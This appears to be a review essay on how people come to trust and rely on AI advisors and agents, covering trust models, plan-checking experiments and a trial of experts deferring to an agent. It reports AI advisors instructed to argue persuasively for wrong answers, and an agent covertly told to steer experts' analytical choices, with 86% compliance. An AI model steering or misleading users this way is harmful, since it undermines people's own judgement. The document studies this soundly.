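In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures does not affect the final level of trust. In the example above, 20 successes and one failure always lead to a trust level of 0.79. But if the failure comes first, trust drops from 0.60 to 0.46, and the user may give up on the AI before she sees the successes.

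The order of successes and failures seems to affect trust more than the Beta model allows. Patricia Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes an experiment on early and late errors in a series of legal decisions, studies of delivery planning, and interviews with logistics professionals. Across this work, some first experiences anchored people's reliance, so they did not adjust it properly and temporarily relied on the AI too much or too little. With large starting values, the Beta model can represent an initial opinion that changes slowly, but it cannot give early results more weight than later ones.

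Kahr also found that people became more tolerant of errors as they got to know a system, so trust can recover. She adds that this tolerance may not always be appropriate. It is reasonable if the error was one of the occasional failures a user should expect, but it is a problem if the error is a sign that the AI has become worse or that the work has moved on to something it does badly.

In the Beta model, trust can lag far behind a change in the AI's performance. After 100 results from an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same user's trust is 0.74. If the AI then starts to get only half its answers right, ten more results lower her trust only to 0.67, although it would eventually settle at 0.25. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability never changes. This was true of their drones, but it is risky to assume for a project that lasts months, because the developer may replace the AI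 model in that time.

Trust and reliance may also recover at different speeds. Kahr found that they changed differently over time, so a person who starts using an AI again after an error does not necessarily trust it again.

### From one task to the next

Someone may ask a general-purpose AI system to correct a letter, plan a journey and analyse a spreadsheet in the same afternoon. Biswas and colleagues tested whether people form their trust in the AI afresh for each task. They fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, and varied the order of the tasks.

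People carried some of their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Participants who rated its accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. In a simpler analysis the difference was about four points, but that analysis did less to adjust for people who rate every AI highly. Once the researchers accounted for what people believed, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task made no further difference.

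Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because success at one task can be some evidence, though weak, of general ability. A user who has watched an AI system fail at easy grammar has some reason to be careful with the travel plans it makes. But she can't tell how well its performance on one task predicts its performance on another, and in this experiment the evidence was misleading for anyone who went from grammar to pictures.

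People also learned slowly within each task. Before each task, participants said how they would rate the AI after one right answer and after one wrong answer. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how firmly participants held their first opinion and to calculate how much each later result should have changed it. Participants' opinions changed in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have. Since each task lasted ten rounds, many participants would have carried their beliefs into the next task before those beliefs had caught up with the AI's real accuracy.

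This experiment always paired each task with the same level of AI accuracy, so it is hard to separate the effect of a poor AI from the effect of a grammar test. It also used prepared answers, so the size of the carry-over may differ with a real system.

### Errors that people do not notice

Participants in these experiments with AI and drones could see whether the machine had been right. If users have to spot errors themselves, the AI can look much more accurate than it is. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and its user notices 30% of its errors. Out of 100 answers, she notices nine of the 30 errors, so the AI looks 91% accurate to her.

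With a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, the Beta model predicts that her trust will settle at about 0.77. If she noticed every error, it would settle at 0.44. The model also predicts that she would trust this AI slightly more than one that is right 90% of the time but makes only obvious errors. A system can therefore gain trust by becoming more accurate or by making errors that are harder to notice.

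People can notice a smaller share of errors as their trust grows. Muir and Moray found that operators with more trust in the automation monitored it less, and Lee found that operators watched untrusted automation more often. If our user relaxes and notices only 10% of the errors, the same AI seems right 97% of the time, which gives her even less reason to check.

In the calculation, every unnoticed error counts as a success, and she never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. Real users sometimes reject good answers, which would lower their trust. Li and colleagues warn that their model may not hold when people get no immediate feedback, and Guo and Yang say theirs needs changes to handle delayed results.

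### Five conversations with an AI advisor

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people do not learn the outcome. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. On average, participants got about half the questions right.

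Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

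| Experiment | Advisor | Told the correct answers? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
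| 4 | Conversation with a person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

*Share of participants who switched to the advisor's answer in the final round*

The 123 students in Experiment 1 talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and saw the correct answer after each conversation. They relied on the helpful AI more than the unhelpful one, so they had learned something from its record. But on the final question, about which they felt unsure, 61% still followed an AI that had just argued for four wrong answers in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In a survey after the last conversation, the students who had talked to the unhelpful AI rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

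Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students but did not tell them the correct answers. The AI's record then made no difference. Almost nine in ten students in every group switched, and reliance showed no clear trend from one conversation to the next. The Beta model would predict this, since nothing is added to either total when people see no outcomes.

The two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in other ways. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made the final test harder for the AI by choosing the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The AI then argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to the AI if it had been helpful and 21% if it had been unhelpful. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference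 that was not statistically significant.

These students had good reason to trust the AI, but everyone who switched gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, so the 67% shouldn't be read as good calibration. Feedback protected people from an AI with a bad record, but it also made them more likely to follow an AI with a good record when it made its first mistake. Liu's warning that people can learn to rely on a dependable AI and then suffer when its quality drops applies here.

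Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line answer from the AI, with no discussion. Far fewer of them switched, but when given feedback they also relied more on the helpful AI (25%) than the unhelpful one (6%). People can apparently learn from an AI's record of right and wrong answers without any conversation. Conversation made the AI more persuasive, whether it was right or wrong.

Experiment 4 compared AI advisors with human ones. The 263 decision-makers were US adults recruited online, and all of them got feedback. Their advisor was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant told to argue for a given answer. In the final round, the advisor was right half the time. A helpful record made a large difference for the AI (90% against 55%) but no significant difference for human advisors (51% against 45%).

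An older paper, *The dynamics of trust*, found a similar difference in simulated process control. Trust affected how people divided work with both automation and human partners, but the link was weaker for human partners. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to be more consistent, and so treat a machine's past results as better evidence of its future ones. Another possible explanation is that the human advisors explained even correct answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall", in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

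### Noticing an error without learning from it

The students who got no feedback could still tell good advice from bad to some extent. In Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting several wrong answers did not make them more careful in the final round.

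Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI is unreliable. If so, the calculation about unnoticed errors is too optimistic. A user who rejects a doubtful answer may not count it as a failure unless something confirms her suspicion. Some of the nine errors she notices would then leave her trust unchanged.

People's stated opinions differed more between the AIs than their behaviour did. In Experiment 2, students rated the helpful AI 3 out of 7 for how often it had been wrong and the other two 4, but they relied on all three equally. Someone who saw only the questionnaire might have concluded that the students were beginning to calibrate their trust.

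Resistance to false answers also depended on confidence. Jones and colleagues estimate that, across all four experiments, people who were 50% confident in their own answer were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. People mostly consult AI about things they are unsure of, which is where this resistance is weakest.

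### Does trust start high or build up?

Many models describe trust as something a machine earns. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), for example, people watched a robot clear a table of objects such as water bottles and a wine glass. Their trust rose gradually as the robot succeeded and fell when it failed.

Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the AI began high and fell when people saw evidence of errors. They had also expected people to begin cautiously and rely on the AI more as it proved itself. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before the AI had a track record, people who disagreed with it switched to its answer 83% of the time. The rate was 90% after four correct answers, which was not a significant increase, and fell to 55% with the mixed AI.

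This does not prove that a good record adds nothing. A rate that starts at 83% has little room to rise, and the first conversations included more true answers than the final ones, which made the starting figure look higher. When Jones and colleagues compared only conversations with the same balance of true and false answers, reliance rose from 74% to 90%, though this analysis was exploratory and a further check gave a weaker result.

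It is also unclear how much of the high starting figure reflects trust, since people may switch because the AI's argument convinces them, whatever they think of the AI. In Experiment 3, students who saw only a one-line hint and disagreed with it switched about 30% of the time in the first round, far less often than those who had a conversation. The experiments therefore show high initial reliance on AI that argues for its answers, but are weaker evidence of high initial trust.

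The two accounts are partly compatible. In Guo and Yang's drone data, the starting value of *a* was on average higher than that of *b*, so their participants also began with a favourable view. A table-clearing robot is unfamiliar and can visibly drop a glass, whereas most people have already used a chatbot, and its fluent prose makes mistakes harder to see. When people begin with high trust, successes can raise it only slightly, so most of the change comes from failures. Li and colleagues' results fit this, since correct advice mainly kept trust from falling. So when people don't notice failures, there is little to lower their trust.

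### When people can learn without feedback

In other experiments, people could judge an advisor without learning the correct answers. Jones and colleagues discuss a 2000 study by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, in which participants guessed the dates of historical events and saw an advisor's estimates. A very wide range suggested that the advisor was unsure, and a date of 1450 for the US constitution would have shown that the advisor knew little. A choice between two answers reveals less about the advisor, and an AI can make an implausible answer seem plausible with a good explanation.

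People may also use agreement as a substitute for feedback. Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung found in 2021 that participants came to trust advisors who confidently agreed with them. Agreement is a useful clue if people are usually right, because a good advisor will then agree with them often, but it is a poor guide to a chatbot that tends to agree with everyone. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing first answers that were wrong half the time and having the AI agree with half of them, so their experiments may understate what people can learn about AI in a field they know well.

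The experiments have other limits. Each participant had only five short conversations in a single session, on quiz-like questions with two possible answers, and earned nothing extra for correct answers. The AI was instructed to argue for false answers as persuasively as it could, whereas an AI that makes mistakes unintentionally might express doubt or back down. Each experiment also used only one AI model, and newer models have since replaced both. Studies that follow people for weeks can show whether longer experience makes up for missing feedback.

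In each experiment described here, people also saw the outcome of either every step or none, while in most real work they see some. Biswas and colleagues point out that users often get quick evidence of whether an AI is right, for example when they run code or follow a citation. In an extended task, such evidence may exist for some steps and not for others. In the earlier charity example, the employee will know within seconds if the AI's chart fails to appear, but may never learn that it sorted the donors badly. Since people carry beliefs from one task to the next, a run of working charts could raise her trust in the sorting as well, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

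## Planning and delegating work in steps

Someone who accepts an AI's plan accepts many linked answers, usually before seeing how any of them turns out. Trust that suits single answers may be too high for a plan, partly because the steps also have to fit together. A travel plan can include a good train and a good hotel and still fail because the train arrives after the reception desk closes.

An answer that looks best on its own may lead to worse results later. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge AI systems on whole sequences of interaction. For example, a programmer may prefer an immediate suggestion to a clarifying question, even if the question would lead to better code by the end of the week. Rating each output separately would favour the suggestion.

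### Ten steps at 95%

In the earlier example, ten steps are each 95% reliable, and any error spoils the result. A user who checks the work and fixes every error she catches improves the odds of a correct result.

| What the user does | Calculation | Plans that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0.95^10 | 60% |
| Catches half the errors at every step | 0.975^10 | 78% |
| Catches half the errors up to step five, then stops checking | 0.975^5 × 0.95^5 | 68% |

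Catching half the errors cuts a step's error rate from 5% to 2.5%, which gives the 0.975. If she stops checking halfway, she gets less than half the benefit (8 percentage points instead of 18), because correcting a step doesn't help if a later one fails. Stopping early is a realistic worry, since researchers have found that people check less as planning with an AI goes on. Even if she checks every step, she would have to catch about 79% of the errors at each one for 90% of plans to succeed.

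The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Without this assumption, an unchecked ten-step plan whose steps are each 95% likely to be right could succeed between 50% and 95% of the time. The success rate is 95% if all errors come from one misunderstanding that ruins every step in 5% of plans and leaves the other plans untouched. It is 50% if errors never occur together, so that each of the ten steps spoils a different 5% of plans.

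Agents often make errors that lead to further errors. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines whether agents know when not to act, describes an agent that had to verify a reservation. The user had supplied a booking reference, but the verification tool needed an internal number, which the agent should have looked up. The agent gave the tool the booking reference instead and treated the resulting error message as final.

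Linked errors can make checking either more or less effective. If one misunderstanding affects all ten steps, and the user has a separate 50% chance of noticing it at each step, she will miss it in only about one plan in a thousand. But if she misses it at step one because she shares the misunderstanding, she will probably miss it at step ten too. Timing also matters when errors spread, whereas with independent errors, checking only the last five steps would give the same 68% as checking only the first five. Catching a spreading error early saves more work, although it may be easier to see later, once something has visibly gone wrong.

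### An experiment on plans and their execution

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how far people trust an agent's plans and whether involving people improves the results. They analyzed data from 248 people, recruited online, who carried out six everyday tasks with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment, in a simulated environment. The plans for setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were correct. The plans for exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair had flaws. People in a pilot study had considered these three tasks riskier.

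Of the four groups of participants, one could edit the plan, one could intervene while the agent carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither.

- **In planning**, participants could add, delete or rewrite steps, or split one step into two.
- **In execution**, they could approve the agent's next action, give written feedback so that it tried again, or choose the action and fill in the details themselves. If they disliked the result, they could have the agent redo the step.

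Participants could not go back to the plan once execution had begun. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one plan, and 114 of the 124 who could intervene in execution changed at least one action.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. The researchers called trust in a plan calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 out of 5 or distrusted a lower-rated one. Trust in plans was calibrated only about half the time in all four groups, although the researchers had expected editing to make people more critical, as debugging does for programmers. Involvement in execution did not improve calibration either.

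The reason is clear from the people who could not edit, and so judged the original plans. They trusted both the flawed plans and the correct plans about 87% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

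*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found signs that people trust an AI's plan more after the AI has refined it, even though the same model writes the revision and is no better at planning than before.

One weakness of the calibration measure is that a flawed plan can still work and a correct one can fail. With no human involvement, the agent paid the credit card correctly 78% of the time despite its flawed plan. It arranged the Japan trip correctly only 6% of the time, despite a correct plan, because it tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Someone who trusted the card plan and distrusted the trip plan would have been right about most of the outcomes, but both judgements would have counted as miscalibrated. In the group with no control, however, people trusted the two plans at similar rates, 79% for the card plan and 81% for the trip plan.

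### When involvement helped and when it did harm

Involving people did not reliably improve the results.

| Task | Original plan | No control | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
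| Flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

*Share of participants whose task ended with a correct result, by the stage they could control*

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant, but some of the individual tasks show why involvement had mixed effects. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent left one out because it took only one action per step. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. Those who could intervene only in execution couldn't add the missing step, so none of them succeeded.

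In the Japan task, the plan was sound but problems arose during execution, so control over execution helped. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people with that control ended up with a wrong result. In the alarm task, people who could edit the plan did worse than those who had to accept it. Editing lowered the average rating of all three correct plans.

An older experiment had a better result. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) asked people to add constraints to the plans of a conventional AI planner, which did not use a language model. The constraints raised the plans' expected return by 10%. People could supply information missing from the planner's model of the world. In the alarm task, the agent already had all the information it needed, so an edit was more likely to remove something useful than to add it. Some of the improved plans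 differed from what participants had expected, which the researchers thought could reduce trust.

The agent executed tasks much more accurately when the plan was better. It got correct results in 1.8% of cases when the plan was rated 1 or 2, 59% when it was rated 3 or 4, and 66.7% when it was rated 5. These figures do not isolate the effect of planning, because the tasks differed in other ways and the currency task supplied many of the worst plans. Still, they are a reason not to treat planning and execution as independent steps.

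Even a careful reader of the plans would have missed many of the problems, because the plans contained no sign of them. The agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases with a top-rated plan. In about half of these failures it got a detail of an action wrong, and in nearly all the others it failed to produce a valid action.

Agents have improved greatly since GPT-3.5-turbo, so these success rates are out of date. But it may well still be hard to tell a flawed plan from a sound one, since newer models write more fluently and their remaining flaws are probably less obvious.

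### Checking claims in three steps

If people judge whole plans badly, they might do better by judging one step at a time. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people, who each checked ten factual claims against extracts from Wikipedia. An AI system split each claim into three smaller ones. For example, it split a claim about an international trade agreement into the claims that the agreement is a treaty, that its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and that all World Trade Organization members have joined it.

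All participants gave a verdict before and after seeing the AI's, as in a standard single-answer test. The groups differed in what else they did or saw:

- **One-step group**: judged the whole claim, then saw only the AI's verdict.
- **Visible-steps group**: judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's verdict along with its three smaller claims and its answer to each.
- **Step-by-step group**: judged the three smaller claims themselves before seeing the AI's answers.
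- **Step-by-step group with ratings**: did the same, and also rated how useful each extract was.

The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was right about seven and wrong about three.

| Group | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) | All 10 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Visible steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Step-by-step with ratings | 74% | 32% | 62% |

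*Average accuracy of final verdicts*

He and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step workflow can help when the AI's advice is misleading. The table supports this only in comparison with the visible-steps group, who saw the AI's steps without working through them. That group was more easily misled. Its relative self-reliance (RSR, the share of their own correct answers that people kept when the AI was wrong) was 0.47, compared with 0.65 in the step-by-step group and 0.73 in the one-step group. But on the three misleading claims, the step-by-step group was no more accurate on average than people who saw no steps, and it did worse when the AI was right.

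One claim, about a Native American chief's service in the Second World War, suggests why. The claim was true and the AI's verdict was correct, but the extracts did not contain enough evidence to settle one of the three steps. Accuracy was 80% in the one-step group and 50% in the step-by-step group. On a false claim that also had an unverifiable step, accuracy was only 3 points lower in the step-by-step group. People who work step by step may treat a gap in the evidence as a reason to reject the whole claim, which gives the right answer when the claim is false.

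The study also measured how people did at the intermediate steps. On average, participants judged 73% of the smaller claims correctly, and 64% of their ratings of the extracts matched an expert's. He and colleagues call both measures "appropriate reliance", but participants judged the smaller claims before they saw the AI's answers. The measures therefore show how well people did each step with the AI's breakdown and choice of documents, not whether they knew when to accept its answers.

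People who did well on the steps were also more likely to get the final verdict right. He and colleagues split the two step-by-step groups in half by accuracy on the smaller claims. The more accurate half gave the right final verdict 70% of the time, compared with 58% for the less accurate half. The more accurate half accepted more of the AI's correct advice but was no better at resisting its wrong advice. This comparison cannot show that careful work on the steps led to better verdicts, since people who are good at checking facts tend to do well on both. Even the more accurate half did no better than the average person in the one-step group.

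The workflow had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, although the share of final verdicts that matched the AI's ranged from 72% to 83% across the groups. A person's general tendency to trust automation predicted their reported trust much better than the workflow did.

As He and colleagues note, the three parts of each claim were largely independent, so a mistake about one did not change the others. The steps in most plans depend more on one another, and it remains unclear whether checking steps in order helps more when an early error would spread.

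### What experienced planners need

The people in these experiments spent less than an hour with the AI and had no one else to answer to. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, they report that the experts came to trust the system over time even though they could clearly point out its flaws.

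That kind of knowledge depends on the system behaving consistently. Inconsistent results disrupted the growth of trust. Frequent attempts to improve the system did too, because they left the experts with less control over it and less understanding of how it worked. An update can therefore make a planning system more accurate but harder to use well. For example, if a planner has learned to add half an hour to every route through a city centre, and the developer fixes the underestimate without telling her, she will allow too much time for those routes.

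The experts also overrode correct AI decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, a planner might reject the most efficient route because it would give the same driver a third late finish in a row. A single-answer test would count this as underreliance, but the planner may have judged the route well and wanted something the system did not consider. Kahr's thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, similarly concludes that social and ethical considerations affect trust and reliance alongside the AI's performance. Interviews can reveal such reasons, which accuracy scores miss, but they cannot show how often an override helped anyone.

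In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), hospital planners who tried a prototype for scheduling nurses wanted to know the reasons for its advice. One asked why the system forecast more staff absences on 16 March. Without an explanation, a planner can't tell whether the forecast reflects something she already knows about, such as a school holiday, or a fault in the data. The same planner felt a little more confident by the third use. Such familiarity makes a system easier to work with, but three uses are little evidence of its reliability. Another participant said, "I trust the system," while a third warned that blind reliance could spread planning errors until they affected patients.

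### What checking costs

Involvement in every step takes time and effort. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He and colleagues paid participants who controlled both planning and execution for about ten extra minutes, on top of an estimated half-hour. Those participants got correct results in 56% of tasks, compared with 54% for people who had no control. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and controlling execution increased effort. People were also less confident in whichever stage they had worked on. That may have been a healthy reaction to seeing the agent's mistakes, but it did not help them tell good results from bad.

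In the fact-checking study, the group that rated every extract reported the highest mental load and had the lowest accuracy. Rating the extracts was supposed to make people examine the evidence more carefully, but it did not improve their judgements of the smaller claims.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how serious a failure would be. In the ten-step example, catching half the errors at every step prevents about 18 failures in every 100 plans. If each check takes five minutes, the user spends 50 minutes checking each plan. This saves her time overall only if a failed plan would lose her more than about 4 hours and 40 minutes. So she should probably check a plan for moving a company's payroll to a new bank, but could skip the checks on a plan for a weekend's meals.

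This assumes that she never spoils a correct step, but participants did so when they edited the alarm plan. Suppose she catches half the errors but also spoils 2% of the correct steps. The success rate then drops from 78% to 64%, only slightly better than with no checking. If she spoils more than about one correct step in 38, the success rate is lower than with no checking. This threshold falls as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct steps to spoil.

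It therefore makes sense to concentrate on steps where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, and on those where the user knows something the AI does not. People seem to draw some of these distinctions already. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), participants used an AI system to coordinate events by email. With experience, their comfort with letting it handle planning tasks such as tracking progress and assigning time slots rose from about 5 to 6.5 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it write and send emails, where an error could embarrass them, stayed lower, rising from about 3 to 4.3.

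He and colleagues found that involving users in execution brought more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. But the currency task shows the risk of not correcting the plan first, because users can't approve or correct a step that is missing from it. They suggest that the agent could first carry out the whole plan in a simulation, so that the user could see the plan and its results together and decide whether either needed changing. In the currency task, the user would have seen one completed transaction instead of the two she had requested. A simulation is less useful when the result takes months to appear or depends on how other people respond.

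An agent can also decide for itself when to consult the user. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which the agent looks for unclear choices before carrying out a plan. It asks the user only about those with serious consequences, and waits for an answer before doing any work that depends on them. It also reviews its results after carrying out a plan or after a long stretch of work (by default, ten tool uses or five minutes of activity). This takes much less effort from the user than approving every action, but it works only if the agent recognises unclear choices, and an agent that confidently picks the wrong itinerary won't ask about it.

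## Sensemaking and choices with no single right answer

A traveller who accepts the wrong itinerary from an agent has overrelied on it, but many choices in extended work have no wrong option. For example, the employee of the charity with falling donations could count donors as lapsed after 12 months without a gift, or after 24. Both definitions are reasonable, and they may lead her to different groups of donors. If the AI system suggests 12 months and she agrees, nobody can say whether she relied on it too much.

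### From overreliance to deferral

Overreliance is undefined for a choice between two defensible options. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are also undefined, because they count only questions that either the person or the AI, but not both, got right.

Sensemaking is hard to score even when researchers have an answer key. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. One fact in the key named the person whose cheques a suspect had deposited, the account number and the bank. An extracted version included only that the two people had financial ties, which is enough to form the right hypothesis but leaves out the details needed to check it. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for hypotheses directly, it covered 10 of the 15 in the key, six of them in full.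 Amateur analysts in an earlier study had covered only four, but all in full, so which did better depends on how much the details matter.

Deferral means letting the AI settle a choice, including one with no single correct answer. Agreement with the AI is, alone, poor evidence of deferral. Suppose 80 out of 100 fundraisers would choose the 12-month definition on their own, and the AI always recommends it. Then 80% of them would agree with the AI even if none of them read its advice.

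To measure deferral, researchers have to vary the advice. They can flip a coin for each person to decide which of two options, A or B, the AI favours, and then compare the two groups:

deferral = (share choosing A when the AI favours A) − (share choosing A when the AI favours B)

If the advice has no influence, 80% of the fundraisers choose 12 months in both groups and deferral is 0. If everyone follows the advice, deferral is 1, or 100 percentage points. The coin also makes it easier to interpret the share of people who agree with the AI. With two groups of equal size, that share is (1 + deferral)/2, so it is 50% when the advice has no influence, whatever people prefer.

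This measure describes groups better than individuals, because each person sees only one version of the advice. It also doesn't show whether deferring was unwise. Someone with no preference between 12 and 24 months might sensibly take the suggestion and spend her time on something else.

### A trial with a coin flip

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026) to test whether experts defer to an AI agent, in this case Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Joren and Tamkin work for Anthropic, and Herdagdelen was in its fellows programme. They wanted to examine the assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that an agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

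The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), reports that all of them had passed a test of the subject and that 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But a German article, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), reports that nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less and that the participants were new to farming, the subject of the task.

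Each participant analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend or end it. The service would be worth extending if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board had not defined productivity. Participants had to make four analytical choices to reach a recommendation.

| Choice | The two options | Followed the agent |
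|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | All farms equally, or larger producers more heavily | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time (difference-in-differences), or levels of productivity with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

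For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would lean towards. Instructions hidden from participants told the agent to raise the matter and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. Suppose the service led farms to harvest 5% more per hectare but also to spend 4% more. The increase in yield per hectare would be enough to satisfy the board, but yield per unit of cost would rise by only about 1%. Two analysts could make opposite recommendations without either making a mistake.

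Across the four choices, participants chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time. Deferral was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, participants would have chosen the same option either way, and about half of those choices matched the lean by chance.

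Already having an opinion only partly protected participants from being swayed by the agent. In 38 cases, a participant took a side before the agent did. Participants switched sides 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One of them had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different approach on two of the choices, and the participant told it to use its recommendation.

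IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, says that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. The trial had 50 participants, most of whom followed the agent on most choices, so it could easily have missed a real difference. But people could plausibly defer to an agent they don't much trust, since a good argument can persuade them whatever they think of its source.

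### Did the agent's priors settle the analysis?

Herdagdelen and colleagues conclude that participants let the agent's assigned priors settle most of the analysis. A prior here is a leaning that someone brings to the data instead of deriving it from them. The argument, extended to ordinary work with AI, has five premises:

1. Both options were defensible for each choice, so the data alone could not settle it.
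2. A coin flip set the agent's lean, so any consistent link between the lean and people's choices came from the agent.
3. People followed the lean in 86% of choices.
4. The four choices shaped the estimate, and the estimate largely determined the recommendation.
5. Agents have leans of their own in ordinary use, without a coin flip or hidden instructions.

The random assignment makes it hard to dispute that the agent caused most of these choices. It is more debatable whether both options were equally defensible. An agricultural economist might say that a board about to spend money on subsidies should care about yield per unit of cost. If so, some of the participants who followed the agent towards yield per hectare overrelied on it in the ordinary sense. That would be a worse result for them, since they followed the agent towards either measure.

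Some evidence suggests that agents have leans of their own. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Such a lean could matter more than the ones assigned by coin flip in the trial. Those differed from one participant to the next and would tend to cancel out over many reports, but in ordinary work an agent's own lean would push all the analysts who used it in the same direction. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus between teams that use the same model.

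The 86% may not carry over to ordinary use, however, because the researchers told the agent to argue for its side. An agent without such instructions might write one option into the code and not argue for it. An analyst could then miss the choice and have nothing to disagree with, or notice it and perhaps find it easier to change because the agent had not defended it.

Human experts also reach different conclusions from the same data. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), 146 research teams each estimated the effect of the same policy, at first with few constraints on their methods. The middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points, nearly as much as the improvement the farming board was looking for. So the agent in the trial did not replace an answer that independent experts would have agreed on.

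Deferring to AI could change the source of that variation, though. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses an earlier project in which many teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams' own beliefs were a major reason their results differed. When the researchers gave two AI coding agents a prompt stating an anti-immigration belief, each agent's average estimate hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

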